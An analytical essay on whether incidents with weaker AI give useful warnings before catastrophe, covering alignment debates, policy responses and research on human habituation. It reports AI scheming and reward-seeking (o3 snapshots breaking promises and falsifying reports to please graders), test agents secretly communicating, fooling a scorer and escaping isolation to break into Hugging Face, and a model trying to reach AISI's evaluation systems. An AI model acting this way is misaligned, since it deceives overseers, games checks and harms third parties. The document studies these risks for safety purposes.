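Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky and Soares in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He mainly objects that they see two conditions where he sees a continuum. He argues that AI's skills differ from people's, so some will pass human level years before others, and there will be no single moment when AI becomes superhuman. In hacking, for example, AI might first match a top expert of 2025, then a top team, then a leading state, while defenders use AI too. Many possible failures are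 worse than a leak of private data but less severe than the death of everyone.

In the discussion below the post, Barak applied this to Bob, arguing that many generations of Bobs will come between the mock town and a real country, doing the work of an intern, then a senior employee, then perhaps a mayor. For the catastrophe to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while being unable to do anything else perfectly. Barak considers this possible but highly unlikely. If models do develop a tendency to pursue their own aims covertly, he expects it to change gradually across generations, and people to see increasingly large failures.

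Barak forecasts warnings but does not claim that people will heed them. People might explain each failure away. Humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all", rather than having missed its only shot.

Barak also calls the before-and-after argument anti-empirical, because it seems to dismiss every success with today's AI as evidence from before the gap. One critic in the discussion replied that nobody denies that weaker systems teach useful lessons, but that someone who has learned to prevent three kinds of failure still needs an argument that the same methods will prevent a fourth that has never occurred. Another critic said the situation would at least seem much saner if developers could nearly eliminate the failures they already know about in current models, including lying and deleting users' code.

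Barak's argument is strongest if many companies release each generation of models and the public uses them. It is weaker if the laboratory route dominates, because a developer that keeps its best models to itself will see only the failures that happen inside the company.

Another participant described a harder case for Barak. In it, every scheming AI (one that hides its real aims so that it can pursue them later) above capability level 5 can avoid detection, and AIs can take over at level 10. Researchers can then study only schemers below level 5, and what they learn has to work up to level 10. The ones they catch may also be unrepresentative, since a schemer that is bad at hiding may differ in other ways from one that is good at it. This participant still thought researchers would probably get to study scheming in advance, but might have very little time and few distinct systems to work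 with.

The case requires the AI to be patient. A model at level 6 can't take over, and its developer will probably replace it before it can, so it has a reason to wait only if it wants a later model to take over. Barak finds it implausible that a model would care only about takeover and also identify with its successors. If different models want different things, some will probably act too early and get caught.

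### One small step at a time

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that people never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only have to align an AI about as capable as they are, which then helps to align a slightly stronger successor, and so on. Each step is meant to be manageable because the overseer deals with a system only a little more capable than itself, and the amount of work that goes into oversight grows with capability.

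The first system does not have to be perfectly aligned. Suppose it reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take an expert twelve months. Developers could ask it to build a system that is reliable on twenty-four-month tasks, then repeat the process. The essay calls this a basin because partly aligned systems would tend to become more aligned. Some early systems might be able to take over, but they would have to disobey instructions on a task much like the ones they trained on, which is very different from suddenly finding themselves in charge of an army.

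Whether this works depends partly on whether errors shrink or grow along the chain. Suppose one number *e* could measure how far a system's aims are from the intended ones. Each generation passes on a fraction *c* of its error, and training adds a new error *d*, so that

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *c* · *e*ₙ + *d*

If *c* is below 1, the error settles at *d*/(1 − *c*) over successive generations. With a starting error of 1, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, it levels off at 2.5. If *c* is 1.2 instead, the error reaches about 19 after ten generations. The basin argument amounts to a claim that *c* is below 1. Nobody has measured anything like *c* for real systems, and misalignment is surely not a single number.

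Even a stable error might become dangerous as systems grow more capable. MIRI argues that many goals are harmless in a weak system but dangerous in one capable enough to pursue them to an extreme. If a weak system is safe with an error of 5 but a very strong one is safe only with an error below 1, a chain of increasingly capable systems whose error levels off at 2.5 still ends with an unsafe one.

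A commenter on the essay also doubted that overseers would notice the errors. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as though it was holding a ball, because the human graders could not tell the difference. An AI trained on human judgments of alignment plans could similarly learn to produce plans that merely look convincing. The essay replies that the first trusted AI does not need to do much more work than people can evaluate. That seems right for the first few steps, if developers take them slowly enough to check the results. But it helps little against a schemer, which would deliberately pass its flaws on to its successor while appearing to correct them.

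### What happened as one model trained

The dispute has recently become a little more empirical. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, often according to an automatic grader. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from a model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

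Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how reward-seeking a model was by changing what it believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which said that the grader rewards one thing and that users or OpenAI's leadership want the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The more closely the two copies' behaviour followed the grader's preferences, the more reward-seeking the model was.

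Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The early experiments concerned trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and leadership. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

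In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

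The two columns together show that the late snapshot's honesty depended much more than the earlier one's on what it expected the grader to reward. The results for a grader that rewards honesty, where broken promises fell from 24% to 9%, would alone suggest that training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

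This affects the last two steps of learning. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong rule is training on more varied cases, but a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants will do well on those too. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier research in which training against misbehaviour generalised significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They expect reward-seeking to increase in future models because developers are using far more reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising their circumstances.

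This evidence still comes from one run, on a narrow set of tasks, with beliefs that the experimenters had implanted. Part of it supports Barak, because the change was gradual, the model was nowhere near able to take over, and researchers found and measured its fault. They could do so because they had intermediate snapshots, which developers rarely share, and a method that doesn't rely on the model admitting anything.

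Developers will not always have such a method. Much of their oversight depends on monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Jakub Pachocki (2026) likewise expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. If so, researchers will have more trouble with the first step, noticing a fault, just as the faults become more serious.

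Safeguards against misuse have improved over the same generations of models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time that AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between one generation and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system, but developers evidently learned from earlier attacks. However, a successful jailbreak is obvious to whoever finds it, so the evidence is more encouraging about faults that are easy to recognize than about faults that a model might conceal.

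### Lessons for institutions

A technical lesson about one kind of system may not hold for a new kind, but lessons about how people organise themselves do not become obsolete when developers change how they train models. For example, a company learns whom to call when a model does something alarming, a government learns how to get access to a model before its release, and a court decides who pays for the damage a model causes.

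AISI is an example. The *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's first general report, published by the UK government in December 2025, draws on two years of government-led testing. Many of the results will be out of date, but the government still has people who know how to test a new model, and developers who are used to giving them access. According to AISI, it also agreed in 2026 to share research findings and good practice in evaluation with its Australian counterpart, so other countries don't have to learn everything for themselves.

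AISI has also had an incident of its own. During one test, a model trying to cheat ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage, and AISI published what had happened. That trick may never work again, but the habits of recording, investigating and disclosing incidents would be just as useful with a stronger model.

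These institutions still depend on technical lessons. Companies that are required to report incidents can't report the ones nobody has detected. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All three need some way to find out what a model did and why. A testing body that has lost this ability might keep approving models, and its good reputation would make the approvals more misleading.

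Courts face a similar difficulty. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. To decide whether a developer was careless, a court needs evidence about what the system did and what the developer could have known. Courts could also keep applying a precedent after the facts behind it have changed. For example, a court might rule in 2027 that a developer took reasonable care because its model passed the standard safety tests. Five years later, models might recognise those tests and behave well only during them. A developer could still cite the ruling, and would have less reason to pay for better tests until another court or a legislature changed the standard.

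Legal liability also makes developers pay only after the harm, so it encourages care only about accidents that courts and claimants would survive. For a catastrophe that would destroy both, the useful institutional lessons are about how to stop a system beforehand, for example by giving someone the power to delay a release or by rehearsing a procedure for shutting a model down.

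## Whether incidents with weaker AI lead governments and companies to act

A testing institute that can recognise a dangerous model still cannot stop anyone from running it. That takes a law, a court order or a company willing to give up a profitable plan. Many people expect a frightening incident to prompt such action. Weaker AI can provide these warning shots, but there may be none if takeoff is sudden.

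An incident with weaker AI works as a warning shot only if several conditions are met. People outside the company involved have to learn what happened, identify the right cause, and stay concerned until a decision is made, which can take years in a legislature. Somebody has to have a workable proposal ready. The resulting decision has to bind developers and address the larger danger as well as the incident itself.

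Even if each of these five steps is fairly likely to succeed, all five together are unlikely to. If each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, a single incident has about a 17% chance of producing the right measure. Gradual change helps by supplying more incidents, and with four independent ones, the chance that at least one produces the right measure is slightly better than even. But real incidents are not independent. If companies keep them secret or Congress is deadlocked, the same obstacle will probably prevent the right measure after all four.

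### How disasters change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three things that develop more or less separately: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists work on, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Large changes become possible when the three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. The window usually closes quickly, so advocates need a proposal ready before it opens.

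Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that open such windows in *After Disaster* (1997). In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. The act required tankers to have double hulls, but gave owners until 2015 to retire the last single-hulled ones. Birkland found that disasters lead to less change where no organised group of experts is ready to make use of them.

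The public could see the oil spilled in Alaska, but an AI incident may leave only records on the developer's own computers. The public may therefore depend on the developer to report it.

### Two forecasts about early warnings

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Buck Shlegeris, a co-founder of Redwood Research, predicted that in a slow takeoff, many alignment problems would appear first in systems that couldn't cause a catastrophe, and companies would do a lot of work on them. For example, researchers had proposed using one AI to help people evaluate another, and Shlegeris had come to think that developers would obviously do a simple version of this anyway, because they would be used to asking AI questions. In a fast takeoff, he expected that the danger would never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people already worried about catastrophe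 would do most of the alignment research.

Shlegeris expected more people to work on alignment later, and concluded that today's safety researchers should look for the parts of the problem those people would neglect. He didn't predict that these later researchers would succeed, and he feared that they might not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead.

In the commentary he and Christiano published on Christiano's essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky had already given reasons to doubt that such incidents would lead to action. He argued that an AI that can hide most but not all of what it does has a reason to do nothing suspicious. An earlier, weaker AI would partly understand its situation and avoid some of the things its operators would object to. He expected the operators to be pleased that it knew what they considered bad. If they recognised the danger instead, he thought they might stop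 and try to fix the AI, but they would fail and somebody else would go ahead.

Yudkowsky also doubted that alarm leads to sensible action. Governments were alarmed about Covid, but they let the US drug regulator proceed at its usual pace and didn't rush to build more vaccine factories. He thought people who expect a crisis to prove them right tend to imagine that everyone else will then react as they would.

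The two forecasts are compatible if they apply to different faults. A company will fix an assistant that deletes customers' files because customers complain, but nobody complains about an AI that behaves well only because it expects to be caught if it misbehaves. Shlegeris's argument depends on how many serious faults have early forms that people can see.

### The break-in and how people learned of it

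In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate and were helping each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

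The damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

The public learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16 and attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose system it was. OpenAI acknowledged five days after the disclosure that its models were responsible. According to OpenAI (2026), its security team had also noticed the activity, but Hugging Face was already containing it by the time the two companies made contact.

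Within days of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reported that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Associated Press). The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission made it harder for other companies to stay silent about their own incidents, or less risky to disclose them.

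An incident inside a company has no outside victim to report it. In its later lawsuit, California alleged that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, at least two thirds of these incidents could not have served as warnings to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt also notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been communicating in unsanctioned ways during training since May, yet the attack still happened. California alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before it.

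### Disagreement about the cause

OpenAI first described the break-in as mainly a security problem. In July it emphasised that the agents were intensely focused on a narrow testing goal, and that safety and security had to keep pace with capabilities. Its August 26 technical report added that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. On that account, better-isolated tests and closer monitoring would do much to prevent similar incidents. But the report also included plans to change how OpenAI trains models, so the company did not treat the incident only as a failure to contain the agents during testing.

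According to the news site The Decoder, METR proposed that independent investigators check whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning had taught the agents to behave this way, and whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's own investigation could not make these checks, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and planned fixes. The investigation also covered almost nothing outside a single week in July.

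*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the main cause was a badly isolated test, OpenAI could fix it within months. If reinforcement learning taught the agents to cheat, isolation would contain them for a while, but later models would have the same tendency and be better at escaping. If commercial pressure led OpenAI to take risks it knew about, the remedy has to change what companies gain from taking such risks. All three could be true, and a measure that addresses only one would leave much of the danger.

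Officials also choose an explanation for an incident that fits their powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is examining whether OpenAI and Anthropic treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. California's suit relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. A company can stop misleading the public by promising less, without making its models safer. The nuisance claim addresses the danger more directly, because a judge who accepted it could order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models.

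### What was already under way

Some apparent responses began before the break-in. In June, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The same month, Florida sued OpenAI over harm to consumers.

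The FRONTIER Act, a bill to require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, reached the House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill had different requirements for developers of different sizes. Such a bill takes more than two days to write, so the break-in almost certainly did not cause it. Congress already had proposals ready when the opportunity to act came, as Kingdon would recommend.

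OpenAI's own response is the easiest to attribute to the incident. It shut down the unreleased prototype involved and tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed its work somewhat. At first it gave few details, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on July 23. OpenAI announced the outside investigation on July 29 and published its technical report 36 days after its admission. California's lawsuit, filed on November 16, also centres on the break-in.

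The federal response followed a series of incidents. The FTC began its investigation in the summer and sent the two companies subpoenas on October 14. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, linked the subpoenas to several cases in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The week before, a White House task force had ordered companies to report and fix incidents immediately, in response to a separate case involving Anthropic and government systems. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is a poor example of a response to a warning shot, because its chief executive said no incident had prompted it.

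The repeated disclosures probably helped keep attention on the subject. On September 13 Trump was still playing down the need for his administration to restrain AI, although he accepted some regulation. By the end of the month six companies had signed safety commitments at the White House, and in early December, twenty weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, officials were still setting deadlines for them.

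More people also joined the effort, as Shlegeris predicted. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate, citing the summer's incidents and calling for binding standards. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies signed it alongside groups that had long worked on AI safety. The signatories warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, but both already specialised in AI risk before the incident. The evidence that more people joined is therefore stronger for advocacy than for technical work.

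The clearest sign of a change in Congress is Representative Lori Trahan's new position on state AI laws. In June Trahan, a Democrat, and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding those laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the two other main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The incidents may not be the only reason. Trahan may also have had less need to compromise, because Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill and Democrats won control of Congress in November.

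### Binding measures and declarations

By early December, the responses had produced many promises but no new federal law that set safety standards for developers.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force | Link to the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26 | OpenAI's plan of action | None, OpenAI can change it | Direct |
| Late September | White House commitments by six companies | None | One of several incidents behind it |
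| October 14 | FTC subpoenas | Companies must provide information | One of several incidents behind it |
| November 9 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | None | Unclear |
| November 16 | California's lawsuit | None until a court rules | Direct |
| November 23 | UN appeal for a global framework | None | Unclear |
| By December 4 | Three proposals in Congress | None unless Congress passes them | Partial |

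The September agreement, described as "morally binding" in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, provides for independent audits and stronger internal controls. In December the White House task force and the companies set a deadline of December 31 for hiring outside auditors and January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Companies may well comply, because they have many reasons to stay on good terms with a president. But a company that found an audit too burdensome could drop it without being punished by a court.

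The international responses are weaker still. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026). Governments had been holding AI summits since 2023, so the Paris Call and Guterres's request might have happened without the break-in. Neither stops one developer from continuing after another has paused, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

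California could obtain a binding result, but the fines alone would hardly matter to OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the disputed practices. A court order to change those practices could matter more than the fines or the lost profits, but it would apply only to OpenAI and would come only after a trial or settlement.

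Congress could pass laws that bind every AI developer in the country. By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the policy window was wide open, but warned that a weak draft bill Anthropic was circulating could close it.

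### Whether the proposals fit the danger

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act includes no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

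A requirement for approval before release would not have applied to the unreleased model involved in the July break-in, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The June executive order has the same limitation. The SAFE AI Act fits better, because its evaluators would also test models before companies deploy them internally. But the agents escaped during a test, before anyone had decided how to use them. Preventing a similar incident would require standards for how developers isolate and monitor models during testing, or evaluators who are present early enough to notice problems as they begin.

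The SAFE AI Act also addresses a larger danger that did not arise in July. An intelligence explosion inside one company could happen too fast for anyone else to react. The Act would let the government limit how fast a developer's AI grows more capable and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. No other response goes as far towards addressing this danger.

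Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would have taken effect in June 2028, around when Kokotajlo expects the first fully automated programmer. The main exception is the power to issue emergency halting orders, which the Commerce Secretary would get almost immediately. To use it well, the secretary would need to know what was happening inside a company before the evaluators arrived.

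## How familiarity with capable AI can lower vigilance

An official who can halt an AI system will do so only if the danger seems to justify the disruption. Alarming incidents with weaker AI make officials more likely to act, but people also use weaker AI on a great many days when nothing goes wrong. Someone who has used AI daily for five years without coming to harm may find it hard to believe that the next model is dangerous.

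Habituation is the weakening of attention or caution after repeated exposure that did no serious harm. It can affect a programmer watching an AI agent work, a manager who hears about a close call, a company applying its own safety rules, or a whole population. Researchers had studied each kind of case before AI agents came into use, and the mechanism differs between them.

### Four kinds of habituation

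People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In one of the main experiments they discuss, which Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, volunteers used a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about 33% of those faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well in both conditions. This suggests that people could spot the faults but checked the system less when it seemed predictable and they had other work. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts do this too, and that simple practice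 doesn't cure it.

A near miss can also make people feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. The lucky manager got about the same ratings as the successful one, while the ratings of the manager whose mission failed were significantly different. In further experiments, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose riskier options. The risk felt smaller to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. In a later study, which Newswise reported in 2011, both risk experts and members of the public bought less flood insurance after a near miss and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

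Organisations can come to accept a fault as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any heat damage to the rings, but engineers found such damage in the joints between booster segments after 7 of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters they could inspect. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided that the seals still had enough safety margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, but accepted a little more damage as normal after each safe flight. The night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters objected that the weather was too cold. They could not prove that cold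 would make the seals fail, and their managers overruled them. A seal failed and all seven astronauts died.

A whole public can get used to something in a few years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and Lehner, 2019) compared the number of tweets about the weather in each place with how unusual the local temperature was. The sample was 2.18 billion tweets from known locations, posted between March 2014 and November 2016, according to UC Davis. Unusual temperatures produced more tweets, but the effect weakened with repetition. Moore explained in Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* that the effect starts to decline after two years and is gone after about eight. The paper also found that extreme temperatures still made the tone of people's tweets more negative after they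 had stopped mentioning the temperature, so they had not adapted to the weather itself.

These processes would damage different parts of a society's response to AI. If operators stop looking, nobody notices a fault. If managers treat close calls as successes or gradually relax their standards, the company carries on despite knowing about the fault. And if the public no longer finds such faults worth mentioning, politicians have less reason to intervene.

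### What a clean record proves

It is partly reasonable to feel safer after a long run without harm. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much safer. Suppose a developer has released *n* models without a serious failure, and each release has the same unknown chance of failing. If every possible value of that chance seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the next release fails is

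1/(*n* + 2)

This is the proportion of failures in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After 98 safe releases, it is 1/100, or 1%.

A 1% chance is still large if the failure would be irreversible. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the next *k* releases are all safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). After 98 safe releases, the chance that at least one of the next 99 will fail is therefore 50%.

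People often take much more comfort from a safe record than Laplace's rule supports. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch, so the rule would have given a 1 in 26 chance of disaster on that flight, or about 4%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA managers put the chance at around 1 in 100,000, which they couldn't have learned from 24 flights.

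The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. Challenger's last launch did not, because the coldest earlier launch had taken place at about 12°C and this one took place near freezing. A new AI model is less like its predecessors still if it can do something dangerous that none of them could. Say there is one chance in ten that the next model has such an ability, and that a model with it would fail 20% of the time. If the old record applies otherwise, the chance of failure is

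0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

Another hundred safe releases of the familiar kind would halve the 1% but leave the 20% unchanged, so the total would fall only to about 2.5%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so people who guess differently about new abilities can reasonably disagree about what the same clean record proves.

Gradual progress makes each model's behavior a better predictor of the next model's, but small differences add up. A safety record that began with text-only chatbots is weak evidence about agents that run a company's computers, even if no release between them was a large step.

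*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, describes how this could mislead a developer. In his scenario, AIs fake research data and steal money, and companies respond by training them not to. The number of known incidents plummets and is lowest for the most powerful models. One person extrapolates that a big enough model should essentially never cause an incident. Another objects that the AIs may only have become better at not getting caught. If that is true, the releases counted as safe were not safe, and the estimate from Laplace's rule is based on a false count.

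Laplace's rule also counts near misses as successes, and the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) explains why this can be rational. He describes a safety professional who already knows roughly what share of near misses turn into accidents. If that share is one in ten, and a chemical tank has three near misses a year instead of one, the expected number of explosions has tripled. A worker who doesn't know the share will treat every near miss without an explosion as evidence that the share is low. After 30 of them, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 32 that the next one becomes an accident. The same near misses that alarm the professional therefore reassure the worker, though both are reasoning sensibly from what they know.

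No one knows what share of AI escapes from test environments would end in disaster if the models were more capable, so people can easily mistake each harmless escape for evidence that escapes are harmless.

### How people supervise AI agents

Programmers are among the first people to supervise capable AI agents all day, and they tend to give the agents more freedom as they gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, so better models were probably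 not the only cause. The Decoder suggests that users were also coming to trust the agent more and setting it more ambitious tasks.

The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. This is some evidence that they hadn't simply become complacent. A supervisor who lets an employee work but steps in when something looks wrong may be more useful than one who approves every step. However, the interruptions might mostly have been about code quality, and people who persist through 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up.

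Better evidence about safety came in August, when Anthropic explained why it was replacing most of Claude Code's requests for permission with an automatic check. Users had been approving 97% of the requests. Most were probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes an experiment that tested this. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and in each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

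The decline from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but even at the start of a session the testers let through five of every six dangerous commands. They may have arrived with the habit of approving everything, or never have thought of the requests as a safety measure. They also had less to lose than most programmers because the code wasn't theirs, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's data on ordinary users, about 62% of whom had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking before it ran commands.

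Users were much more critical of Claude's plans for whole pieces of work than of its permission requests, and rejected 39% of the plans. Plans come up rarely and give users something to think about, while permission requests arrive by the dozen and nearly all should be approved. People's attention seems to depend heavily on what a product asks them to review, so developers could preserve some of it by asking fewer and better questions.

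The problem extends beyond programming. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two thirds of the employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. Better AI may make this worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice on 44 job applications. Recruiters with higher-quality AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with lower-quality AI.

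Checking less can be the right decision. Suppose checking an AI agent's command costs a programmer $1 in time and catches half of all harmful commands, and a harmful command does $1,000 of damage. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one command in 500 is harmful, so once the agent improves to one in 5,000, the programmer should stop. But if the programmer then lets the agent work on the company's live customer database, where a harmful command could do $1 million of damage, checking is worthwhile at any rate above one in 500,000. The programmer should start checking again, but the work may feel exactly the same as before.

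The stakes will probably rise. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI systems into more critical settings with broader permissions. They recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task, and weighing what a company gains from broader permissions against the loss of human oversight.

Anthropic's remedy was to rely less on people. Its automatic check caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it had let through, so adding human approval would have raised the proportion caught by about half a percentage point. For today's agents, this is a strong case for the change.

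It also leaves programmers, like the volunteers in the flight simulator, with other work to do and a system that rarely fails. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but a programmer who hasn't had to approve anything for months will have lost the habit, and perhaps some of the skill. The arrangement therefore depends on the automatic check, which will have to improve as agents become more capable.

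### Safety commitments and safety teams

AI developers have also relaxed some of their precautions, occasionally because nothing bad had happened. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. That was probably the right decision, and OpenAI had acted as a cautious developer should. But critics have often cited the episode since as proof that developers exaggerate the dangers of their products.

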